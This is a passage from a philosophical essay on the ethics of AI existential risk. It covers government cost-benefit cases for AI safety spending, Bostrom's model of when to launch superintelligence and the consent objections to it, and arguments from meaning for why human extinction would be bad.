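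Even if the argument rested on infinite value, that might make little difference to what we should do now. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping our descendants to survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value, because a flourishing civilisation would be best placed to find infinite value if it exists. *On infinite ethics* similarly guesses that we should aim for a wise and technologically mature civilisation. This suits people who want powerful AI to arrive safely, although pursuing finite and infinite value could later require different choices, as it does for the descendants who must choose between utopia and endless research.

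An obsession with infinite value would also change our reasons in a strange way. Beckstead and Thomas point out that for someone with this obsession, the main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for somebody to discover how to provide infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Most people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe would say, as they do about cancer, that it would be terrible for those it killed.

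### Infinite value and meaning

Infinity makes it harder to add up what individual people gain, but it doesn't make any of those gains smaller. It does affect significance in Kahane's sense, because if the universe holds infinite value, humanity's share is zero and would still be zero if humanity filled the galaxy. Measured by the sum of differences, our extinction is still the same loss, however many copies of the Earth there are.

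None of this settles whether our lives have meaning. Persson and Savulescu thought that producing something of infinite value would make our lives vastly more meaningful, but their claim was about what people achieve on purpose, and an infinite total of value could exist without anyone aiming at it. Infinite welfare would not be enough either. Anyone who thinks one life in Nozick's experience machine lacks meaning has no reason to change their mind if there are infinitely many such lives. Nagel made the same kind of point about a single life that never ends.

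## The case for AI safety counting only people now alive

An AI catastrophe could kill more than eight billion people who already exist, so even a government that cared only about them would have a reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much safety work would help. It also depends on what people now alive would lose if making AI safer delayed its benefits.

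### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the 2025 volume on longtermism, Shulman and Thornley make their case using cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They argue that democracies can't base their policy on the value of future generations, because many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. They also object that this premise would justify extreme sacrifices today for minute reductions in risk.

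They take their risks mainly from Toby Ord, who puts the chance of disaster over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a "global catastrophe" as one that kills at least five billion people, or five-ninths of a population of nine billion. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

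Agencies price safety by finding out what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's range starts at $7 million, and its main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine development, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to Americans:

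1. The programme lowers each American's risk of death by five-ninths of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes the test even if foreigners and people not yet born count for nothing.

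Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, and the benefit is then over 20 times the cost, using the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate. But the cautious version has little room for error. If the programme lowered the risk by only 0.05 points, it would be worth $323 billion, which is less than it costs. Valuing each year of life at $100,000, a figure they derive from an old benchmark for medical treatments, gives $412 billion, which only just covers the cost.

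The estimate of 0.1 points is also a judgement that nobody can check, though it seems modest. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

The total is also little help in judging the AI spending, which needs its own calculation. At most $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance. Much more would go to preventing pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley think is worthwhile even if no future pandemic is worse than COVID-19.

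### An example for AI alone

At an Axios conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He didn't say how many people would die. If one in five of these bad outcomes killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be 5%. With about 8.3 billion people now alive, that would mean 415 million expected deaths.

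If $10 billion of safety work removed a hundredth of the risk, it would save 4.15 million lives in expectation, including about 170,000 in the United States. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, the American lives alone would be worth about $600 billion, sixty times the cost.

Nobody knows whether $10 billion would reduce the risk that much, so a more useful question is how small a reduction would still justify the spending. For the US government, removing one six-thousandth of the risk would be enough. But with a reduction that small, each life saved would cost about $146,000, even counting lives saved anywhere in the world, while the malaria charity in Thornley's earlier example saves a child for $4,500. To match the charity, the safety work would have to remove about half of one percent of the risk, over thirty times as much. It is therefore much easier to show that governments should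 pay for AI safety than to show that donors have no better use for their money.

Neither comparison depends on how good the distant future will be. Agencies use the value people place on their own survival, so someone who expects the next million years to be miserable could accept every step of the argument.

### How much longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley think that a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. The most effective measures would pass a cost-benefit test anyway, and each measure adopted reduces the benefit of the next. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would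 halve the second. Whichever is adopted first lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, and the other then lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

The main exception is what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and later rebuild civilisation. These would save very few people now alive. But many citizens care whether humanity continues, and Shulman and Thornley want governments to count what those citizens would pay to help it continue. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. Governments would then give weight to future generations to the extent that present people care about them.

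For AI, "almost as much" depends on whether fairly cheap measures would work. If safety required decades of delay, the two policies could lead to very different choices. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation might deprive people of cures for diseases but don't include this loss in their calculation. Bostrom counts it among the main losses in his work on existing people.

### Bostrom's view in 2003

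After counting the lives lost through delay and extinction, Bostrom considered in the same 2003 paper how someone who cared only about existing people should act. He assumed that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He judged this a very large disaster, but similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. For such a person, he concluded, reducing existential risk should be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and they should choose what to work on according to where they could do the most good.

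That answer assumes that nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance of someone living that long below about 1%, because medicine might one day stop ageing and people have a poor record of forecasting technology. A person with a 1% chance of living for a billion years would lose ten million expected years of life to extinction, compared with 40 years without that chance.

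Bostrom admitted that extra resources might not make anyone much better off, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he doubted that extra years of healthy life must lose their value in the same way. If those years keep their value, existing people have an enormous stake in avoiding extinction and an equally large one in staying alive until the technology arrives. They should want progress to be both safe and fast, and may have to trade some of one for the other.

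### Forty years against 1,400

In 2026 Bostrom applied this reasoning to superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics do, because 170,000 people already die every day. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

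He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he gives people an average of 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, and at a constant 0.07% a year people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

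**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 60 more years, compared with 40 without a launch, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x would have to be below 33%.

| Years left after a successful launch | Risk below which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
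| 41 | 2.4% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 400 | 90% |
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 1 million | 99.996% |

As in Bostrom's comparison of safety with speed, the number of people cancels out, so the threshold would be 97% for both a village of 800 and a world of eight billion. But the result still depends on a large number, which is now the length of each life rather than the number of lives, as it was in Bostrom's 2003 count. Someone who distrusts arguments from trillions of future people has some reason to distrust this one too, since nobody has ever lived to 130, let alone 1,400.

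The threshold also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing enough to give them 700 more years, the threshold would fall from 97% to 50%. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would make it reasonable to wait much longer. For example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in fifty years' time, when most people now alive could still expect to be alive.

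### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious option, which is to wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's timing model adds this option. Until the launch, everyone has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left. The risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. For any launch date,

**expected years = years lived before the launch + (chance of being alive at the launch × chance that it succeeds × 1,400)**

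Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its size each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 45%, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. The chance of dying during that year is only 2.5%, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 10%, another year raises the chance of success only from 90% to 91%, which is too small a gain to justify the deaths. Waiting stops being worthwhile after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

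| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and it can also be short if safety hardly improves, because people gain little by waiting.

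Many of these launches would still be extremely dangerous. In the example that starts at 50%, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait, and the launch would then have a 19% chance of killing everyone else.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away, and the risk of launching it starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until the system exists. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. The best pause before launch is 1.3 years. If developers could build the system sooner, the best plan would be to build it at once, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%.

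He is wary of turning the model into a policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, and one that exempted national security might move the work into military programmes. A temporary ban might become permanent.

### What discounting and quality of life change

Bostrom's first timing model counts a year of life in the distant future as fully as next year. Many people care less about later years, so he also tries discounting them by 3% a year. After discounting, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the longer life is less than twice as good as an ordinary one, instead of 35 times as good. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

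The best waiting time also gets longer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

Superintelligence might also make each year of life better, which is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. The next table again uses a 3% discount rate and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

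| Quality of life after launch, compared with now | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| 10 times | 32% | 4.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 34% | 3.6 years |
| Any higher multiple | 34% | 3.6 years |

Once life after the launch is good enough, the years before it hardly count, and all that matters is the chance of living until the launch and surviving it. Making life after the launch a thousand times better then multiplies the value of launching today and of launching in three years by the same amount, so this gives no reason to prefer either date. An enormous benefit therefore doesn't require anyone to be reckless here, because people who wait still have a chance of getting it.

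Discounting can even have the opposite effect if the improvement is large enough. An impatient person who expects an ordinary life that lasts slightly longer will want to protect the next few decades, while one who expects a life ten times better will resent each year of delay.

Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year of life less than the one before. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He uses a moderate version of this preference, with its strength taken from studies of health decisions. If life after the launch is twice as good, this preference lengthens the wait modestly, from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Someone much more averse to such gambles would wait longer.

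### What life-years leave out

The model treats death as the worst result of a failed launch. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, launching would be better than never launching only if the risk of failure was below about 49%, even though success would still bring 1,400 years. Changing the value of the bad outcome matters as much here as cutting the size of the good one.

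Average life expectancy also doesn't show who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of people killed rather than the chance that everyone dies. Then a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would think this made the launch right. A 96% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to a person who wants humanity to continue, because the survivors of the first launch could have descendants. Bostrom has answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to read it as showing what risk is acceptable.

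Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left should want a launch in about four months, while a child with seventy years left should want one in 14 years. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date for society as a whole earlier.

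Society should instead wait longer if years after about seventy add no value to a life. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, while the young would still have their normal lifespan to lose. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that more years still have value at eighty, but it doesn't show whether the thousandth year would be worth as much as the eightieth.

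Another objection is that people care about more than how long they live. A commenter on the version Bostrom posted on LessWrong points out that people also want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He adds that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now.

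The reply about children covers only relatives who are already alive, so a couple who hope to have a daughter in ten years cannot count her. Bostrom says the wish that the world should not end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he put off and which "might never get done".

Even moderate concern for that question would change the answer. In the example that starts at 50%, the best launch time for people now alive is after 9.4 years, which gives them about 910 expected years each. Waiting 22 years would give them about 787, but it would lower the chance that the launch ended humanity from 19% to 5%. Some people would surely give up 123 expected years for that reduction in risk.

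A different commenter objects that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a small chance of immortality. In Bostrom's simple model, a medieval kingdom would have been roughly indifferent about using an elixir that had a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 97% chance of killing everyone on Earth. With a 4% chance of success, the kingdom should have used it, and we would almost certainly not exist. Bostrom thinks a view with this implication may deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each plausible moral theory has a share of the votes, but he doesn't claim that the view is correct.

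### Who gets to decide

Häggström accuses Bostrom of presenting reckless conclusions while leaving himself a way to disown them. If challenged, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later. He also fears that politicians and AI executives will treat the paper as permission to race ahead.

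Häggström's more substantial objection is about consent. He suggests that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would reject the whole idea rather than name a figure, even 1%. He finds it hard to defend the paternalistic reply that people are confused about what they really want, when a mistake would kill everyone. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

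Bostrom partly answered a similar complaint on LessWrong. He says it is useful to work out the risks and benefits of surgery beforehand even though the patient makes the final decision, and that the same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he wants to know how people should try to influence it.

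Bostrom is right that analysing a choice doesn't take it away from anyone, but his comparison with surgery makes the lack of consent more troubling. A surgeon who was sure an operation would add years to a patient's life would still have to ask, and one patient's agreement would not allow the surgeon to operate on the whole ward. A company that launched superintelligence would be like a surgeon operating on everyone at once, including people who had refused.

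### Barnett on effects nobody can predict

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gives a more practical reason to focus on people alive today. He thinks we should usually do what benefits the billions of people who exist now or soon will, rather than give them negligible weight because of highly speculative ideas about what might happen in millions of years.

This argument rests on the difficulty of predicting distant effects, so it doesn't require anyone to deny that distant people matter. If a delay means that a woman dies of a cancer that AI would have cured, that harm is fairly predictable. We can do little more than guess whether the same delay will make the galaxy better or worse in a million years. If our guesses favor neither outcome, they cancel out, and the choice depends on the effects on people now alive. Tarsney took the difficulty of prediction just as seriously,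 but found that even a small chance of a lasting effect could outweigh everything else.

Extinction is a difficult case for Barnett's argument, because one distant effect of extinction is easy to predict. If everyone dies in 2035, no humans will be alive in 2135 or later. The argument works better against plans to improve the values of a civilisation thousands of years from now. It may also apply to AI takeovers that leave an AI civilisation behind, since it is very hard to say how good that civilisation would be.

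Someone who sets the distant future aside still has Bostrom's reason to hurry and Shulman and Thornley's reason to pay for safety. The choice between speed and caution depends on how large the risk is and how quickly research can reduce it. Barnett also counts people who will soon exist, which favours more patience than Bostrom's model does, because a girl born in 2030 could wait until 2050 for superintelligence and still be young when it arrived.

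## Reasons from meaning to prevent extinction and to care less about the far future

People alive today may need others to come after them for their own lives to be meaningful, even if they give no weight to those later people's welfare. Someone who spends her career on a vaccine that won't be ready until after she dies relies on there being people to vaccinate. Several philosophers have tried to explain why extinction would be bad without counting the lives it would prevent. But meaning can also count against longtermism, if people live more meaningfully when they help those whose lives they understand.

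### Why people need successors

In *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Few of us would be indifferent just because we wouldn't be there to see it, and few would stop to work out whether the end of all love and joy outweighed the end of all torture. Scheffler concludes that we care about more than our own experiences, and that our dismay doesn't come from adding up good and bad consequences.

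Some of the dismay is about the people we love, who would all die suddenly. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone can still live to old age, but no one will be born after them. James imagines people becoming apathetic, losing interest even in sex, and doting on dolls and pets. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of the things they do. He calls this the "afterlife conjecture", where "afterlife" means other people living on after us.

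Cancer research is one of Scheffler's clearest examples. A scientist who doesn't expect a cure in her own lifetime is seldom discouraged by this. But if humanity were about to die out, a cure would probably never come, and even an immediate one would help few people for long. The main purpose of this work is to help later patients, which seems to count against Nagel's doubt that effects in the distant future could make something matter now if it didn't matter already. Scheffler thinks much political reform and the upkeep of traditions would lose their point in the same way, but he is less sure about art and scholarship. He suggests that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding, because we normally think of a life as having a place in a chain of generations.

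Everyone now alive will die before very long, and we don't treat this as a catastrophe. In James's novel, people still die at the ordinary time and the only difference is that nobody new is born, yet this is a catastrophe. Scheffler infers that in one respect the birth of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we can go on valuing things when we expect to die, but not if we expect nobody to come after us. He accepts that people in the infertile world would also fear having nobody to look after them in old age, but thinks they would despair even if robots could look after them.

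If this is right, Craig was wrong to look for meaning in our own survival after death rather than in the people who live after us. Scheffler observes that people who expect no life after death mostly still care about their work and their friends, and he doubts they would manage so well without successors. He doesn't claim that successors give our lives a cosmic purpose.

An AI catastrophe might come without warning, so that nobody would despair at being in the last generation. Sudden extinction would then do the kind of harm Scheffler describes only if the value of what we do depends on humanity actually surviving, and not just on our confidence that it will. We seem to think it does. Scheffler asks whether we would be satisfied with a drug that gave us a false belief that humanity would continue, and he expects most of us to say no. He points out that this shows only what we believe, and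 we could be mistaken. We seem to be right about cancer research, since research that never leads to a treatment fails whether or not the scientist finds out.

### Whether a distant end matters as much

Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. Scheffler says that if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's death, the boy might have a point. Scheffler thinks we need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after us, but don't insist that it last forever. He isn't sure we have a reason for needing the one and not the other, and suspects that we just don't know how to think about billions of years.

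The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the published lectures in Boston Review, worries that the argument could imply that no human life has value. If a life can have value only when some later lives do, the last generation's lives would be worthless. The generation before would then have no valuable successors, so its lives would be worthless too, and so on back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money and collapses when no more join. He thinks we can escape the conclusion because many goods, including conversation, dancing and helping someone in distress, don't depend on what happens later.

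Scheffler himself makes the weaker claim that many of the things we value depend on the future. Relief from severe pain, for example, would matter as much as ever in an infertile world, and friendship probably would too. To see how much difference this makes, suppose the goods that Johnston lists contribute 50 units to the lives of each generation, and projects handed on to the next generation add half the value of that next generation's lives.

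| Generation | Value of its lives |
|---|---|
| The last | 50 |
| One before the last | 75 |
| Two before | 87.5 |
| Five before | 98.4 |
| Ten before | 99.95 |
| If humanity never ended | 100 |

On these numbers, a generation with no successors loses half of the value it could have had, while a generation loses almost nothing if humanity ends ten generations later. This would explain why the infertile world is horrifying and Alvy is funny. But it also means that a few more centuries would satisfy most of this reason for wanting humanity to survive. Johnston reports that Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought Scheffler had found a self-interested reason to want successors. He adds that such a reason might extend only a few generations ahead, so protecting later people would still require some impartial concern for them.

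### Humanity as something worth keeping

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to keep humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has "final value", meaning value for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response to that value. People often think about great works of art and natural wonders this way. Someone can want to save the blue whale from extinction without thinking that the oceans should contain as many blue whales as possible.

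The second answer is useful to people who share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. Steele showed that being neutral about every extra person makes it hard to say that extinction would be worse than a flourishing future. If humanity itself has value, its extinction is a loss even if nobody is worse off for never being born.

It is less clear what we should give up to preserve this value. People who love a cathedral will pay to repair the roof, but they wouldn't let the builders die to keep it standing. It would similarly seem wrong to keep humanity going through a thousand generations of misery because it is good that humanity exists. In a paper for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Toby Handfield expects a similar conflict. He argues that the main reasons to delay extinction will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, and that impartial reasons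 will probably come to favour ending the species. Our descendants could then face a tragic choice between those attachments and projects and what is impartially best.

### Humanity's unfinished projects

Frick's answer would apply even to a humanity that never changed. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, thinks extinction would be bad partly because it would leave humanity's projects unfinished. He takes the idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours aren't complete.

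Knutzen's main example is science. Its goal is a systematic understanding of nature, and people can get closer to that goal or perhaps even reach it. He says such a project has "progress-value". He assumes that art has no goal that artists could one day reach, and repeats the story that Picasso came out of the painted cave at Lascaux saying that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It may still be valuable to go on making art. Knutzen calls this kind of value "perpetuation-value", and thinks most explanations of why extinction is bad, including Scheffler's, depend on it.

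Knutzen argues that the value of completing science is a kind of meaning and can't all be welfare. Even if future discoveries made nobody better off, it would still seem meaningful for people to find a single theory of all the physical forces, or to learn how common intelligent life is. He also imagines a choice between a long future in which culture hardly develops and a shorter one in which it reaches its full potential. If the average life is equally good in both, the longer future contains more welfare, but the shorter one seems more meaningful.

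This meaning belongs to what people do together. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that takes several lifetimes. Only one runner crosses the finishing line, but the whole team wins, including runners who died long before. He denies that this requires humanity to be a being with its own interests, since a runner can want her team to win without thinking the team is anything more than its members.

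He also thinks that moral goals can't explain why humanity should continue. Feeding everyone may be more important than launching another space probe, but it is something to do if people exist, not a reason for them to exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

On Knutzen's view, this reason to prevent extinction would lapse if people completed science and every other project of this sort, and it would never have existed if they hadn't started any. Someone who expects AI to speed up research enormously might therefore expect the reason to lapse within a few generations. Knutzen admits that his view would be very implausible as a complete account of why extinction is bad, but he offers it as one explanation among several.

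Even after the last discovery, though, science might still give us some reason to keep humanity going. Knutzen considers the objection that cultural achievements are as pointless as a chain of people holding lamps in a pattern visible only from space, which nobody will ever see. He answers that science is different because people take part in it and care about it. But then a complete theory of nature would seem to lose much of its point if nobody were left to read it.

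### Wolf's account of meaning and Masny's reply

Knutzen applies the idea of meaning in individual lives to humanity. He follows Susan Wolf's account, in which meaning comes from "actively engaging in projects of worth". A person must care about a project, the project must be objectively valuable, and the person must work on it. Taylor's Sisyphus, once the gods have made him love rolling stones, meets the first and third conditions but not the second. A doctor who saves lives but is bored by the job fails the first. Wolf also describes the Blob, a character who drifts through life without engaging in anything.

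Wolf uses "project" loosely, to cover ongoing activities and relationships as well as finite tasks. She says people looking for examples of meaningful lives think first of figures such as Mother Teresa, Einstein and Cézanne. But she thinks a person whose life is already meaningful enough may have no self-interested reason to want more meaning.

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, asks what would follow if collective meaning worked in the same way, but doesn't try to prove that it exists. He first concludes that many of our reasons from meaning would never lapse. If Cézanne's painting and Mother Teresa's charity gave meaning to their lives, then making art and protecting people's rights should give meaning to humanity's history. Art can't be finished the way a church such as the Sagrada Família can. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but people have to keep enforcing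 those laws.

Masny's example of art seems right and fills an obvious gap in Knutzen's view, but his moral examples are less convincing. Protecting people from slavery is meaningful work, but it would be strange to want humanity to continue so that people could go on doing it. Similarly, finding meaning in treating malaria doesn't give a doctor a reason to hope that malaria survives.

Masny also argues that humanity's reason to survive doesn't depend on having already started worthwhile projects. On Wolf's account, someone like the Blob has a reason to find something worth doing, and parents have a reason to introduce their children to activities they might come to love. Similarly, a humanity that had never attempted science or art would have a reason to begin, and so a reason to survive long enough to do so.

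Masny's third point responds to Knutzen's objection that a view based on welfare would prefer a single enormous generation to a trillion smaller ones if total welfare were higher. Knutzen thinks his own view gives history a deeper importance. Masny imagines two futures in which billions of people do the same total amount of work to complete science, but it takes fifty years in one and five thousand in the other. The two futures seem equally meaningful. In practice, we should expect a longer future to be more meaningful, but only because science takes a long time.

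Masny concludes that extinction would deprive us of a meaningful future much as it would deprive us of a happy one. If so, reasons from meaning are more like reasons from welfare than Knutzen supposed. He allows that Knutzen could keep his original view by denying that collective meaning resembles individual meaning, but Knutzen would then need a new account of collective meaning.

### Why meaning might favour people alive today

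While Frick, Knutzen and Masny ask what would make humanity's history worth continuing, Riedener asks in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* what would make our own lives meaningful. He concludes that we should care less about people in the far future than about people today. He argues against the strong claim that long-run effects should decide nearly all our choices. In his example, the US government can help Ukraine resist Russia's invasion or spend money on AI safety. If the decision depended only on effects over the next million years, 43 million Ukrainians would be practically irrelevant to it.

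As Riedener sets it out, the argument for that claim relies on the three premises that 80,000 Hours gives for ordinary longtermism. It also assumes that future people should matter to us as much as our contemporaries do, and that helping enough of them takes priority over almost anything else. If the future may include 10²⁴ people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting them is equivalent, in expectation, to affecting a quadrillion.

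Riedener grants most of the premises longtermists need, including that we have reason to create happy people and to act on tiny probabilities, but denies that future people should matter to us as much as our contemporaries. He doesn't think that distance in time matters in itself. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have as much reason as ever to buy your partner a present for a birthday "tomorrow". Owing more to relatives and friends isn't enough to support his view either, because we also owe a good deal to complete strangers, and the needs of a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost everything else. He therefore needs a reason to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today.

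His argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that a good life consists at least partly of objective goods such as friendship and achievement, not only of pleasure and satisfied desires. The second is that life in a million years will be so different from ours that we can't know what its goods will be. For example, people might sense magnetic fields and go to performances of "schmusic", in which magnets move around the audience in patterns.

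Riedener first argues that it would be inauthentic to devote ourselves to such goods. He describes Leah, a Zen teacher who admits to herself that she finds meditation tedious and has never felt the clarity she recommends to her students. She has organised her life around something she doesn't really appreciate. He thinks people who work for the far future are in a worse position, because they don't even know what they are promoting. By contrast, someone who gives to Oxfam doesn't know exactly whom the money will help, but knows roughly what makes those people's lives go well.

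Riedener's second argument is about meaning. Egan donates sperm to a clinic in Buenos Aires, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani, whom she raises alone and with great care. Imani has a wonderful life. When Egan meets her fifty years later, he says that her life adds as much meaning to his own as to Djamila's. This seems false, even if he could have predicted how well Imani's life would go and had once accidentally saved it by hailing a taxi that would otherwise have run her over. Riedener explains this by arguing that a good result adds meaning to your life to the extent that it expresses your own character, concerns and abilities. Imani's love of music and loyalty to her friends express Djamila's care for her, but they don't express anything about Egan.

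Riedener likens Egan to a donor whose money for AI safety contributes, through a million years of unforeseeable events, to a marvellous life. He also compares this donor to a Neanderthal who claims that our enjoyment of classical music gives his life as much meaning as raising his own children did. He concludes that we often ought to help our contemporaries even when we could expect to do more good by working for the far future.

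He concedes a lot to longtermists. He thinks people should do much more for the far future than they do now, partly because it may contain so many people. He also thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety as well as helping Ukraine. His argument about authenticity would fail if pleasure were all that mattered, or if future lives were going to resemble ours. He allows that the flourishing of humanity as a species might have its own value, which we could appreciate and meaningfully pursue. But he doubts that this value could outweigh all our nearer concerns, because the future seemed so important on account of the number of people in it.

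The best reply is that the authenticity and meaning of our own lives seem to matter too little to outweigh so many other lives. Even if far-future people counted 100,000 times less than people today, affecting a quadrillion of them would be like affecting ten billion of us. Riedener answers that a fixed discount doesn't capture his view, since enough future people would outweigh any such discount. He thinks people alive today should sometimes come first, however many future people are at stake, because someone who always treated present people as tie-breakers would be alienated from nearly everything they could understand or directly affect.

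This is a good reason not to give one's *whole* life to the far future, but it doesn't settle most particular choices. A teacher who loves her family and her job doesn't make her life less meaningful by giving a tenth of her income to protect distant generations. It is also hard to see how the argument applies to governments, which have no lives of their own to make meaningful, although Riedener begins and ends with the United States.

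The claim about authenticity is also open to doubt. Parents who vaccinate a baby don't know what she will love at forty, and they may not share her tastes. They still want her to live and to find out for herself what is worth loving. People could care about distant generations in a similar way, though such care is harder to feel for people whose lives nobody can picture.

Riedener's argument has little effect on the case for preventing an AI catastrophe in the near future. He counts anyone living in the next couple of hundred years as a contemporary. If AI killed everyone in 2040, the victims would be people whose friendships and ambitions we understand.

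### How these reasons compare with welfare

Suppose that humanity shrank to ten million people a century and lasted a million years. That would be a hundred billion lives, a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, so on the total view the future would lose 99.9% of its value if the average life were equally good. But most of the reasons from meaning would be almost as strong, because ten million people could carry on our traditions and keep humanity in existence. They could also do science, though probably more slowly. The next table gives the likely answers for each argument.

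| Why extinction is bad | Does the reason grow with the number of people? | Would a small, lasting humanity be enough? |
|---|---|---|
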